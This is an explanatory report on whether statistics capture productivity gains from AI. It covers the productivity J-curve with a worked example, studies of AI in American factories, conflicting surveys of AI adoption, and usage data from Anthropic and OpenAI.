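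### Did the statistics miss the later gains?

When productivity growth slowed after 2004, smartphones, search engines and social media were spreading fast, and some economists revived Griliches's explanation. Many of these services were free, so they added little to measured output.

In 2016, David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf tested whether mismeasurement explained the productivity slowdown after 2004 by correcting the official figures for errors they could estimate. Statisticians had understated progress in IT equipment both before and after 2004, but the error had a larger effect on measured output in the earlier period, when the United States made more of that equipment at home. Correcting for it therefore raised growth more in the boom years than in the years that followed, which made the slowdown slightly larger.

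Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf accepted that free digital services benefited people. But most of those benefits came in leisure time, and economists had never counted such benefits, including those from free television, as market output.

In 2017, Syverson calculated how much output would have to be missing from the statistics to explain the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. If productivity had kept growing by 2.8 percent a year, output per hour would have been about 18 percent higher by 2015, or roughly $3 trillion a year in extra output. Published estimates of what internet services were worth to their users fell far short of that, even though some placed a high value on people's time.

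He also compared dozens of countries where productivity growth had slowed and found that the slowdown was no larger where people used or produced more digital technology. If uncounted digital services were the cause, the countries with the most digital technology should have seen the largest slowdowns. Mismeasurement may still have hidden some gains, but these results make it very unlikely that it hid most of them.

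### How long the evidence took

Computer prices had been falling for decades before Solow's remark, and spending on computers was already high, but neither was a reliable sign of what would happen to productivity. Productivity gains appeared first in the firm data for 1987–94, then in national output per hour after 1995. Stiroh could not compare industries until annual data were available through 1999.

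The first national productivity figures were often misleading. Left Business Observer's *Where's the payoff?* (1997) reports that the government first estimated productivity growth in the second quarter of 1997 at an annual rate of 0.7 percent, then revised it to 2.7 percent. Anyone relying on the first figure would have seen no acceleration that quarter.

Larger revisions came from changes in what counted as output. *Has the Surge in Computer Spending Fundamentally Changed the Economy?* (1998) reported that the national accounts still treated most business software as an expense. They treat a company's AI subscriptions in much the same way today. In October 1999 the accounts began counting software as investment, which raised measured output and capital for earlier years too. Even after this change, Jorgenson and Stiroh found that the price indexes for almost two-thirds of software investment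 were based on the assumption that programmers never became more productive.

Revisions also changed the size of the original puzzle. In 1998 Triplett put labour productivity growth after 1973 at 1.1 percent a year. By 2001 Stiroh's figure for nearly the same period was 1.4 percent, though the two series do not cover exactly the same businesses.

By 2000, after four years of faster productivity growth, most economists accepted that something had changed, though Stiroh still described the statistical evidence for a break in 1995 as "not overwhelming". An acceleration that began in mid-2022 would only now have lasted four years. It took about six years, and a recession, to show that the gains of the 1990s were not just the result of strong demand, and roughly a decade to see that they had ended. In 2014, almost twenty years after the acceleration began, economists were still disputing how much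 computers had contributed to it.

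## Why measured gains arrive late

Gains from a new technology can show up late in national figures for three reasons. Firms may be slow to adopt it, and those that do may be slow to use it for much of their work, both of which delay the gains themselves. Firms may also spend heavily on preparations that the national accounts do not count as output, which makes the economy look less productive than it is.

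### Spread, depth and uncounted spending

The share of American factories using AI can be much larger than the share of production that involves it. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 22.8 percent of plants used some form of AI in 2021, but that AI was involved in only 8 percent of production. This suggests that plants with AI used it for about 35 percent of their production (8 divided by 22.8). If every other plant had used AI to the same extent, the overall share would have risen from 8 to about 35 percent. Any further rise would have required plants to use AI in more of their production.

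Forty-three percent of plant managers cited cost, the main obstacle to adoption, and 28 percent saw no use for AI in their business. Deeper use tends to be slow because firms have to rearrange their work, as factories did for electric motors.

That rearrangement is expensive, and much of the expense never appears as investment. In an example from Sytsma, a company that spends $100 million on a new factory adds $100 million to national investment. If it spends the same amount to develop an AI model, redesign its processes around it and retrain its staff, much of that spending counts as an operating cost.

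### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) works out how productivity figures are affected when output statistics leave out some of what companies produce. Suppose a manufacturer has some of its staff build an online ordering system and teach customers to use it. Those staff make fewer goods in the meantime, so the company's counted output falls while its hours stay the same, and it looks less productive. But the company has also produced something of lasting value that isn't counted, which economists call intangible capital.

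Once the system is running, the company sells more with the same staff and equipment. Statisticians count the extra sales but not the capital behind them, so they attribute the increase to total factor productivity (TFP). Measured TFP growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, and a graph of the error is roughly J-shaped.

To derive the size of the error, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add the missing items to both sides of the usual production equation:

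counted output + uncounted investment = true TFP × F(counted capital, uncounted capital, labour)

F stands for the way inputs combine to make output, and doubling all the inputs doubles it. Taking growth rates and comparing them with the standard calculation gives the gap:

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = s × u − η × (i − a)

- η (eta) is uncounted investment as a share of all output, counted or not, and i is its growth rate.
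- s is the share of all output that uncounted capital earns, and u is that capital's growth rate.
- a is measured TFP growth, which is usually small compared with i.

When a technology is new, firms have little uncounted capital, so s is close to zero. Investment in it is growing fast, so the gap is negative and the statistics understate TFP growth. As the capital builds up and investment levels off, s × u overtakes η × (i − a), so the gap turns positive and the statistics start to overstate TFP growth.

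This version assumes that statisticians know what ordinary capital earns. In practice they usually credit capital with all the income that does not go to labour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for this and also assume that uncounted capital grows as fast as counted capital, at a rate k. The gap then simplifies to:

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = η × (a + k − i)

The statistics understate TFP growth whenever uncounted investment grows faster than a + k, the sum of measured TFP growth and capital growth. Suppose measured TFP grows by 0.7 percent a year and capital by 2.5 percent, so the threshold is 3.2 percent, and uncounted investment makes up 5 percent of output. If uncounted investment grows by 15 percent, measured TFP growth is too low by 0.05 × (15 − 3.2), or about 0.6 percentage points. If it grows by only 1 percent, measured TFP growth is too high by about 0.1 points. A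 country can therefore spend a great deal on uncounted investment with little effect on its measured growth, as long as the spending grows at a steady, moderate pace.

### A worked example

Imagine an economy with 100 hours of work a year, where each hour of production yields one unit of goods. From year 1 to year 5, firms shift 2 hours a year from production to redesigning how they work. Each hour of redesign creates one unit of uncounted capital, which adds 0.2 units to output in every later year. In year 6 the redesign is finished and all 100 hours go to production. Nothing else changes, and there is no other capital.

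| Year | Hours spent on redesign | Uncounted capital in use | Counted output (measured productivity) | Counted output plus redesign (true output per 100 hours) | True TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 98.4 | 100.4 | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 98.8 | 100.8 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 99.2 | 101.2 | 100 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 99.6 | 101.6 | 100 |
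| 6 | 0 | 10 | 102.0 | 102.0 | 100 |
| 7 | 0 | 10 | 102.0 | 102.0 | 100 |

Hours are the only input that statisticians can see here, so measured labour productivity and measured TFP are the same. Both fall by 2 percent in year 1, although the economy is producing as much as before. By year 6 both are 2 percent above where they started. The rise in output per hour is real, but it comes from the capital that firms built, so true TFP, which accounts for every input, never changes.

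Measured TFP growth is too low only in year 1, when spending on redesign jumps. From year 2 it is too high, at about 0.4 percent a year when true growth is zero, even though the measured level of TFP stays too low until year 6. Firms give up 6 units of counted output for the redesign over the first five years and don't recover them until the end of year 8.

All this assumes that the redesign works. If it achieved nothing, counted output would be 98 in each of the five years and then return to 100, and the measured fall in productivity would be real. In year 1, the national figures would be the same whether or not the redesign was going to work.

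### Inferring hidden capital from share prices

Nobody keeps records of most intangible capital, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from what investors pay for companies. If a company has $100 million of recorded assets and its shares and debt are worth $150 million, investors may be paying for $50 million of assets that its balance sheet leaves out.

They ran a regression to find out which kinds of spending go with these hidden assets. The regression estimates how much a company's market value rises with each extra dollar of a given asset. An estimate of $1 means that nothing is hidden, while $2 means that each recorded dollar comes with another dollar of unrecorded capital.

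The 2018 version of *The Productivity J-Curve* used data on American public companies from 1961 to 2017. A dollar of total assets was worth almost exactly $1 to investors, but a dollar of accumulated research spending was worth between $1.90 and $3, depending on which other variables were included in the regression.

For software and computer hardware, the necessary company data did not exist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed that each dollar of either was worth $10 to investors. They based this on a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, which put the value of a dollar of computer capital at about $12. That estimate had a standard error of about $4, so the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from $4 to $20. The size of the correction is roughly proportional to the hidden part of the value, meaning the amount above the first dollar. Assuming $5 instead of $10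 would reduce that part from $9 to $4 and cut the correction by more than half.

The method also works only if investors value companies correctly and pay extra because of hidden capital. If a software company is valuable because it has few competitors, the method counts its expected monopoly profits as capital. A share-price bubble would look like a surge in hidden investment. The estimates for research spending did rise and fall substantially with the stock market.

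### Estimates for software, hardware and research

The 2018 version gives separate results for each type of spending.

| Spending | Corrected level of US TFP | Error in official TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 18.2% above the official level at the start of 2017 | Too low by 0.86 points a year at the end of 2016 |
| Computer hardware | 4.4% above the official level at the end of 2016 | Too high by about 0.2 points in 2016 |
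| Research and development | Almost the same as the official level | Close to zero |

The results differ mainly because each type of investment was growing at a different rate. Companies had spent heavily on research for decades at a fairly steady rate, so the missing output and the missing input nearly cancelled out. Software spending was still rising quickly. Hardware spending had slowed, so hardware had reached the later part of the J-curve, where the statistics overstate growth.

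Brynjolfsson and colleagues first estimated that corrected TFP was 22 percent above the official level at the end of 2017, but lowered this to 15.9 percent in the published version of their paper. They found that AI had a small but growing effect by that date.

Even a correction of 15.9 percent does not explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004, because more than two-thirds of that gap had opened by the end of that year. The 2020 revision of *The Productivity J-Curve* puts corrected TFP 11.3 percent above the official level at that point, and the correction added only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over the next thirteen years. In the 2018 version, the correction made the slowdown larger, at 1.68 points instead of 1.23, because hidden investment had added more to growth during the boom than it did afterward.

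*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to listed companies in five countries between 2006 and 2020. It found that official figures understated US TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year because of software alone. Adding research and organisational capital, which was estimated from companies' administrative and selling costs, raised the largest understatement to 1.6 points, in 2019. The errors were much smaller in Britain, France, Germany and Japan. If these estimates are right, American productivity is further ahead of productivity in those countries than official figures suggest.

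The software estimates are based on limited data. Bounfour and colleagues did not know how much software most companies owned, so they multiplied each company's total assets by the average share of software in its industry. This method can't distinguish a company that invests heavily in software from a competitor of the same size that doesn't. Their US peak for software is also twice the 0.7 points that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for the years after 2006.

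### AI in American factories

McElheran and colleagues looked for the same pattern inside individual businesses, without relying on share prices. They combined production records with Census Bureau surveys that asked about AI in 2017 and 2021. This AI predated ChatGPT and included machine vision, speech recognition and AI-enabled robots. They scored each business on an index of AI use and estimated what happened when the score was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher.

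| Businesses compared | Result of one standard deviation more AI use |
|---|---|
| About 28,500 plants in 2021, adjusted for size, industry, equipment and management | TFP 1.3% lower |
| About 55,000 firms, each compared with itself in 2012 and 2017 | TFP about 2% lower |
| Plants that adopted AI only because they did not lack expertise | TFP 44% lower |
| Firms followed from 2017 to 2021, by their AI use in 2017 | Over four years, employment growth 0.8 points higher, sales growth 0.5 points higher and labour productivity growth 0.3 points higher |

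Before any adjustments, plants that used more AI looked more productive. That advantage disappeared once McElheran and colleagues accounted for plant size, industry and similar factors, and these plants looked less productive than others once equipment was also included. Struggling plants don't seem to have been more inclined to try AI, since McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI.

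The 44 percent figure needs more caution. It comes from comparing plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers did not. Plants without this obstacle scored only 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use, and their output per worker was about 6 percent lower. If AI use caused the whole difference in output, raising it by a full standard deviation would have about twelve times the effect. But this calculation also multiplies the effect of any other difference between the two groups by twelve. McElheran and colleagues apply the result only to plants on the margin of adopting AI, about 3 percent of their sample. The estimates of 1 to 2 percent are a better guide to the typical adopter.

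The disruption seems to have affected both production and management. In the same comparison, plants that used more AI built up stocks of half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Plants more than 25 years old also dropped established management practices, such as reviewing performance figures with front-line staff. McElheran and colleagues calculate that losing these practices could explain about half of the TFP loss at older plants.

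This last finding doesn't fit the simple J-curve, in which businesses build up uncounted capital while their measured productivity is low. The older plants seem to have been losing some of the capital they already had. By the study's estimates, firms younger than about 13 years became more productive with AI, while older firms became less productive. Firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets lost less than others.

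The evidence for later gains is weaker than the evidence for early losses. An extra 0.3 percent of labour productivity over four years is small compared with an early loss of about 2 percent, although the two measures differ slightly. The later figures also cover only firms that survived until 2021, so they leave out adopters that failed before then. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of the gains are less reliable and probably too favourable, and that their data don't show when adopters' gains exceed their losses.

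An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve, but the December 2025 draft describes its findings as consistent with one, which is closer to what the data can support. Generative AI may cause less disruption than factory AI did, since an office worker can start using a chatbot without stopping a production line.

### Can a J-curve excuse any absence of gains?

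Critics can fairly object that the J-curve seems to fit every outcome, because its supporters can credit the technology if productivity rises and otherwise say the gains are hidden or still to come. In his paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson argues that continued slow growth in measured productivity would not show that AI has no effect, even if AI spreads widely. He notes that the statistics may have understated the gains from earlier technologies for well over a decade.

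His argument is logically correct, but it means that slow growth is not evidence of hidden gains. Anyone who claims there are hidden gains has to show that the hidden investment exists.

Under the formula, uncounted investment has to rise by at least 1 percent of output in a year to conceal one percentage point of TFP growth in that year. Concealing a point every year for five years requires a rise of about 5 percent of output in total. If most of that investment is staff time, about one working hour in twenty would have to move from ordinary work to training, redesign and experiments. A shift that large should be easy to detect in surveys of how employees spend their time.

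Several observations would count against a J-curve for AI:

- **No rise in complementary spending.** If firms are not putting more time and money into training, data and new ways of working, there is no growing investment for the statistics to miss.
- **No later gain among early adopters.** Firms that adopted AI early should recover their losses and then overtake similar firms that did not, even after counting the adopters that closed.
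- **No improvement once spending levels off.** When firms stop increasing their investment in redesign, measured productivity growth should pick up. If it stays low for years, the redesign was probably worth less than it cost.
- **No extra market value.** Investors should value heavy investors in AI at more than their recorded assets. In their 2018 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues accepted that a technology which creates no significant intangible capital would not, at that point, qualify as general-purpose.
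- **Weak growth in the wrong places.** If the slowdown is worst in industries that spend little on reorganising, hidden investment can't be the cause.

The method has sometimes produced unwelcome results, which is a point in its favour. It showed almost no J-curve for research spending and made the slowdown after 2004 look worse. But researchers can also set aside results that count against the theory, which makes the test less convincing. Bounfour and colleagues found that investors in some countries valued a dollar of software or research at less than a dollar, which would imply that there was no hidden capital. They treated these results as anomalies and replaced them with the average for all five countries, though they report that assuming no hidden capital in these cases would not have changed their conclusions.

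Following early adopters is the best of these tests because it doesn't depend on share prices or guesses about hidden capital. It also has a rough deadline. If generative AI follows the five-to-seven-year timetable that Brynjolfsson and Hitt found for computers, firms that adopted it in 2023 should show much larger gains between 2028 and 2030.

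## What surveys of firms and workers show about AI use

To follow early adopters, researchers have to know which firms use AI, and surveys disagree widely about that. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) lists four American estimates for the end of 2025: 18, 41, 54 and 78 percent. Published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, according to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the four-country survey of executives.

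The table compares these with several other estimates. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) provides one by reweighting the Census Bureau's business survey. The McKinsey figure comes from the Foundation for American Innovation's *comments on revision to the annual integrated economic survey*, and the household figure from USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026).

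| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | How answers were combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census business survey, December 2025 | US businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Every firm counts equally | 18% |
| Census business survey, November 2025 to January 2026 | US businesses with employees | The same | Weighted by employment | 32% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | 1,032 US executives | Any of seven kinds of AI | Weighted by employment | 78% |
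| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | The same executives | Text generation with large language models | Weighted by employment | 54% |
| Four-country survey, November 2025 to January 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives | The firm uses AI | Average across countries | 69% |
| McKinsey | Workers, about their employers | AI in at least one business function | Share of respondents | 78% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | US workers aged 18 to 64 | Any use of generative AI for the job | Adjusted to match the US workforce | 41% |
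| Gallup, mid-2025 | US workers | Daily use of AI | Share of workers | 8% |
| Census household survey, June 2025 | US adults | Someone in the household used AI as an assistant for work | Share of adults | 21% |

### Why the rates differ

The lowest figure, Gallup's 8 percent, counts only people who use AI every day. Including less frequent users raises the share considerably. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey, 41 percent of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for their job, but 35 percent had used it in the previous week and only 12 percent had used it daily.

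Estimates of AI use depend on whether a survey counts firms equally or weights them by employment, because most American firms are small and most employees work for large ones. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of firms but only 27 percent of employment, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9 percent of firms and 56 percent of employment. The Census Bureau's 18 percent therefore mostly reflects AI use at small businesses. The Atlanta Fed's 78 percent is the share of the workforce employed by firms that use AI, and many of those workers may never use it themselves.

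Allen thinks differences in sampling and firm size probably explain a considerable share of the gap between these two figures. Bonney and colleagues' estimate suggests they explain less than a quarter of it, because weighting the Census answers by employment raises the rate from 18 to 32 percent, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap.

The results probably differ partly because the surveys use different questions. The Census Bureau asks a single question about AI in general. The Atlanta Fed showed executives a list that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing, and a list can remind people of uses they would not otherwise think of. Workers' answers show a similar pattern. The Census Bureau found a rate of 55 percent in 2026 using a list of eleven tasks, while the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers only generative AI, found 45 percent that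 May using a single question.

Executives may also know more about their firm's use of AI than whoever fills in the Census form. At the end of 2025, 10 to 11 percent of businesses answered "do not know". But even if all of them used AI, the firm-weighted rate would have been only about 29 percent. Surveys of executives could also overstate AI use, since senior managers may feel pressure to say that their company uses it.

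Low response rates add to the uncertainty. About 117,000 businesses answered the Census Bureau's extra questions on AI in the winter of 2025–26, only around 10 percent of those asked. Random error is small in a sample that large, but the result will still be biased if firms that use AI are more or less likely to respond than other firms.

Each of these figures measures something different, so none is the true adoption rate. The Census survey best measures the share of businesses that use AI, and the Real-Time Population Survey best measures the share of workers who use generative AI. Allen treats the Atlanta Fed figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools at work.

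### How the Census question changed

The Census Bureau has asked about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey since September 2023. It divides about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and surveys a different group every two weeks, so each business gets the questions every 12 weeks.

The US Census Bureau originally asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used ChatGPT only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that use by this measure rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 10 percent two years later.

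On November 17, 2025, the bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", so the bakery would now answer yes. In the first results, 17.3 percent of firms reported using AI, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group. That was a jump of 7 percentage points, nearly all of it due to the new wording. Use had been growing by about 4 points a year, so two more months of growth would have added less than one point.

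Multiplying the old figures by a constant would not correct for the break, because its effect differed between industries. The reported rate of AI use rose by 47 percent in professional services but by 159 percent in manufacturing, where it went from about 5 to 12 percent. This suggests that manufacturers had been using AI more in their offices than in production.

Ignoring the change in the survey question is especially misleading for large firms. In September 2025, a widely shared chart seemed to show AI use declining among companies with at least 250 employees. About 12 percent of them reported using AI then, compared with about 30 percent in February 2026 and 41 percent in October, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Reported use more than doubled in the five months to February, but much of that increase came from the new wording. The wording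 then stayed the same, so the rise from 30 to 41 percent is real growth in reported use.

The bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026, to comply with an executive order. It now refers to "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI, and includes new examples, such as generative SI for marketing or coding. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the overall rate changed little, from 24.6 percent in the last survey with the old wording to 24.2 percent in the first with the new one. The latest rate, for the two weeks to November 1, is 25.0 percent.

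The total could have stayed stable even if the new name confused some businesses, because the new examples may have reminded others of uses they had overlooked. The share answering "do not know" has risen from 10–11 percent at the end of 2025 to 13.9 percent, though IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) notes that nobody has established a link to the new name.

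Between the two changes, the rate rose by 7.3 points in less than eleven months. Businesses predicted the first part of this increase fairly well. In November 2025 their answers implied a rise of about 4 points over six months, to roughly 21 percent, and the measured rate in mid-May 2026 was 20.6 percent.

### How firms use AI

Most firms that use AI use it in only a few business functions. In Bonney and colleagues' data, 57 percent of adopters use it in three or fewer. The most common functions are sales and marketing (52 percent of adopters), strategy and business development (45 percent) and information technology (41 percent). Production, distribution and sourcing are among the least common.

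Adoption is much higher among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, at between 50 and 60 percent. Even in this group, a substantial share of firms reported not using AI in the previous two weeks.

In the same survey, 23 percent of firms said their workers used AI for their tasks, or 41 percent when weighted by employment. The most common uses of generative AI were writing or editing (85 percent), searching for information or technical help (50 percent) and analysing documents (47 percent). Here too, 65 percent of firms limited use to three or fewer tasks. Two-thirds of users said AI only helped people with their tasks, without replacing any tasks or creating new ones.

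Use of AI by workers was reported by 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent reported using AI in a business function. In at least 5 percent of firms, then, workers use AI that the firm itself has not adopted, for example by drafting emails with a chatbot. The real figure is higher, because some firms have adopted AI, such as automatic forecasting software, but have no workers who use it for their tasks.

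Even the 23 percent may be too low. Firms that reported use by workers employ 41 percent of the workforce, and 41 percent of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey said they used generative AI for their job. Both can be right only if almost everyone at those firms uses AI and almost nobody elsewhere does. The Census survey leaves out government and self-employed people without employees, but that is unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy. Either many businesses miss some of their workers' AI use, or people who answer online surveys use AI more than other workers.

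### "Widespread but shallow"

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on what workers use AI for. They added questions about individual tasks to the Real-Time Population Survey, which reaches about 5,000 adults each quarter.

The US government's occupational database lists 2,040 work activities, too many to ask each person about. Bick and colleagues therefore asked people for their occupation, then showed them the ten most important activities for that job. Respondents selected the activities they did, then those for which they regularly used generative AI. An activity's adoption rate is the share of people doing it who regularly use generative AI for it.

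Across four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, more than 80 percent of occupations had AI adoption rates above 20 percent, but only about 15 percent had rates above 70 percent. Use ranged from 5 percent among animal caretakers to 87 percent among computer and information research scientists.

Adoption rates for individual tasks were much lower. About 40 percent of tasks had rates above 20 percent, and fewer than 3 percent had rates above 50 percent. The highest rate was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information. Nobody reported using generative AI to drive trucks or to collect biological specimens from patients.

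The share of workers who use AI overstates how much work involves it, because a worker who uses it for only one task still counts as a user. Most workers in an occupation may use AI even if only a minority use it for any given task. Suppose each worker does five tasks and has a 25 percent chance of using AI for each, independently of the others. The chance of using it for at least one is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76 percent. The figure would be lower in an actual occupation, where the choices are not independent because some people use AI for many tasks and others for none.

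Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow", where shallow means that many people don't use AI for a task while others in the same job do. This makes AI use hard to predict from the work alone. Many forecasts rely on exposure scores, which rate how much AI could affect a task or occupation. Across occupations, six such scores explained between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in actual use. Clerical workers, for example, use AI less than their scores suggest, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills.

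Workers who had used generative AI for longer used it for more tasks, and those whose jobs included tasks where AI use is common were also more likely to use it for their other tasks. This may be because learning to use AI takes effort at first but then makes each new use easier. It could also be that enthusiastic people start early and use AI for more tasks.

Surveys don't yet show much increase in the time each user spends on AI. The share of workers using generative AI for their job rose from 31 percent in November 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026, but average weekly hours per user stayed flat. Total hours of use therefore grew by roughly 45 percent, almost entirely because there were more users. Experienced users may be spending more time on AI while new users hold the average down, but the average alone isn't enough to tell.

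*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that AI adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms either don't use it very intensively or don't use it at all.

### Comparison with personal computers and the internet

The Real-Time Population Survey's basic questions about AI come from the government's old survey of computer use, so the results can be compared. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, 24.6 percent of employed Americans used a computer at work. In November 2025, three years after the launch of ChatGPT, 41 percent used generative AI. Computer use at work did not reach 49.8 percent until 1997.

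Generative AI has also spread faster than the internet did, if one counts use outside work. By May 2026, 62 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it at work or elsewhere. About half of American adults were online in 2000, six or seven years after the first popular web browsers appeared.

The result depends on both starting dates, which are debatable. Hobbyists and small businesses were already buying personal computers in the late 1970s, and programmers were using generative AI before ChatGPT. The 1984 figure also includes people who worked on older machines, since companies had used computers for decades before 1981. Counting only personal computers would make generative AI's lead larger.

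Another difference is that the government drew a random sample for its computer survey, while the newer survey recruits from an online panel, which may overrepresent people who like technology. Bick and colleagues adjust for age, education, occupation and other characteristics, but they can't adjust for an interest in technology. Reassuringly, their figures for ChatGPT use match those from a Pew Research Center survey that included people without internet access.

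The largest problem is that adoption meant something different in each case. An employer in 1984 had to buy a computer, find room for it and train someone to use it. A worker today can open a chatbot in a browser, often for free, on a computer the employer already owns. Generative AI could spread quickly because computers and the internet were already widespread. Social media might be a fairer comparison, since it also ran on existing devices. According to Goldschlag, the share of American adults who used social media rose from 5 percent in 2005 to more than 40 percent in 2010.

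Technologies that require new equipment spread far more slowly. General Motors began using its first industrial robot in 1961, and sixty years later only 12 percent of American manufacturing plants used robots. If the large gains from AI depend on redesigning how firms work, the early spread of chatbots is weak evidence of how soon those gains will come.

The comparison shows that generative AI has become common unusually quickly for a technology used at work. But adoption rates don't measure how intensively people use a technology, so AI may not be further along in changing work than computers were in 1984.

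### What survey answers leave out

Adoption surveys don't measure how valuable the use of AI is. Questions about frequency and spending help slightly, but a firm can spend heavily on a tool that achieves little. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), the British government's survey of businesses from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, covers how often firms use AI, what percentage of their staff use it and how much they spend on it.

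Some people also hide their AI use, or their employers don't know about it. Early surveys found that many employees used generative AI without approval. Allen doubts that this still explains much of the gap between surveys, because executives now report such high rates themselves. That argument is weaker for the Census survey, where far fewer businesses report any use. Workers had a reason to hide their use when companies worried mainly about security, but some may exaggerate it now that many companies encourage AI. Part of the measured growth could therefore come from people being more willing to report use.

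Surveys can miss the use of AI built into other software. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence in an email program, for example, may not think of that as using AI. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as a lower bound. This problem is likely to grow. If more AI moves into ordinary office software, workers could use it for more of their work while the share who say they use it stays the same.

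## What usage logs and payment records show

Surveys depend on what people remember and choose to report, whereas AI companies record every message their customers send, and payment companies can see what businesses spend on AI. These records are far more detailed than survey answers, especially about how heavily customers use AI. Their main weakness is that each company sees only its own customers, so an AI company's logs contain nothing about people who use a competitor's product or no AI at all.

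### How conversations become statistics

A provider samples conversations, has an AI model sort them into categories, and publishes only the totals. For the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from both Claude.ai, its chat product, and its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. All of them came from one week in February. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) switched to sampling conversations every day, which reveals shorter-lived changes. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

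Anthropic (2026) sorts the conversations by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether the user was working, studying or doing something personal. It also matches conversations to tasks in the US government's occupational database. OpenAI's system for business customers puts each message into one of 60 task categories. To protect privacy, no researcher read individual messages for OpenAI's study of these customers, so outsiders can't check how well the model sorted them.

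Some measures rely heavily on the model's judgement. In Anthropic's March data, Claude classified which conversations had succeeded. By that measure, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than newer users, after adjusting for task, country and other factors. They may have learned to use Claude better, or the people who found it useless may have stopped using it.

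### ChatGPT Enterprise

*How Organizations Use AI*, the August 2026 study of the business version of ChatGPT, draws on four overlapping samples.

| Sample | Size | Used to study |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that adopted between January 2024 and March 2026 | All such customers | Growth in use |
| Organisations with usable job titles | 1,764 organisations, 17.4 million messages | Which workers use it |
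| The subset with task labels | 973 organisations, 8.7 million messages | What they use it for |
| US public companies | 417 adopters, 11,784 others | Which firms adopt |

Output, measured in tokens, grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had adopted by June 2025, it grew about fourfold. If total output in June was 1 unit, those firms produced roughly 4 of the 7 units in March, and firms that adopted later produced the other 3. The earlier adopters therefore account for about 3 of the 6 added units, or half of the growth.

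ChatGPT use accelerated in early 2026 at firms regardless of when they adopted it. A common cause, such as a better model or a change in the product, fits this pattern more easily than gradual learning within each firm, which should have led to acceleration at different times. Longer answers would also raise the token count, even if nobody used ChatGPT for more work.

Public companies that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise are much larger than those that did not. Adopters' median revenue in 2024 was $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for the others, and they had a median of 2,934 employees, compared with 424. Adopters also had higher revenue per employee before they adopted, even compared with similar firms in the same industry. Anyone who compares the two groups without adjusting for these differences will therefore credit AI with advantages that adopters already had. The comparison group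 may also include firms that use other AI tools, such as Claude or Copilot.

Use extends well beyond technical staff. Six months after adoption, engineers and other technical workers made up about 11 percent of weekly users at the average firm, while managers and directors made up 24 percent. Early-career workers and trainees were only 7 percent of users, but each sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while executives sent fewer than average. The study has no data on how many people each firm employs in each role, so it can't show whether junior staff are more likely to use ChatGPT at all. Message counts also don't measure the value of the work.

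Everyone who wrote the study works for OpenAI or worked on it as a paid contractor. The company also limited the public-company data to a random sample of accounts to avoid revealing too much about its business. OpenAI chose what to measure and what to release, though none of this makes the findings wrong.

### Spread, concentration and delegation

People use these products for many kinds of work, though a few activities dominate. In a given week, more than half of active ChatGPT Enterprise users use it for documentation or technical writing, and nearly half use it for technical digital work. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), which covers Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, finds that people in nearly every occupational group often use it to refine content. Requests for programming help vary much more between industries. The study suggests that such gaps may show where use could deepen, but workers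 in some industries may request little programming help because they do little programming.

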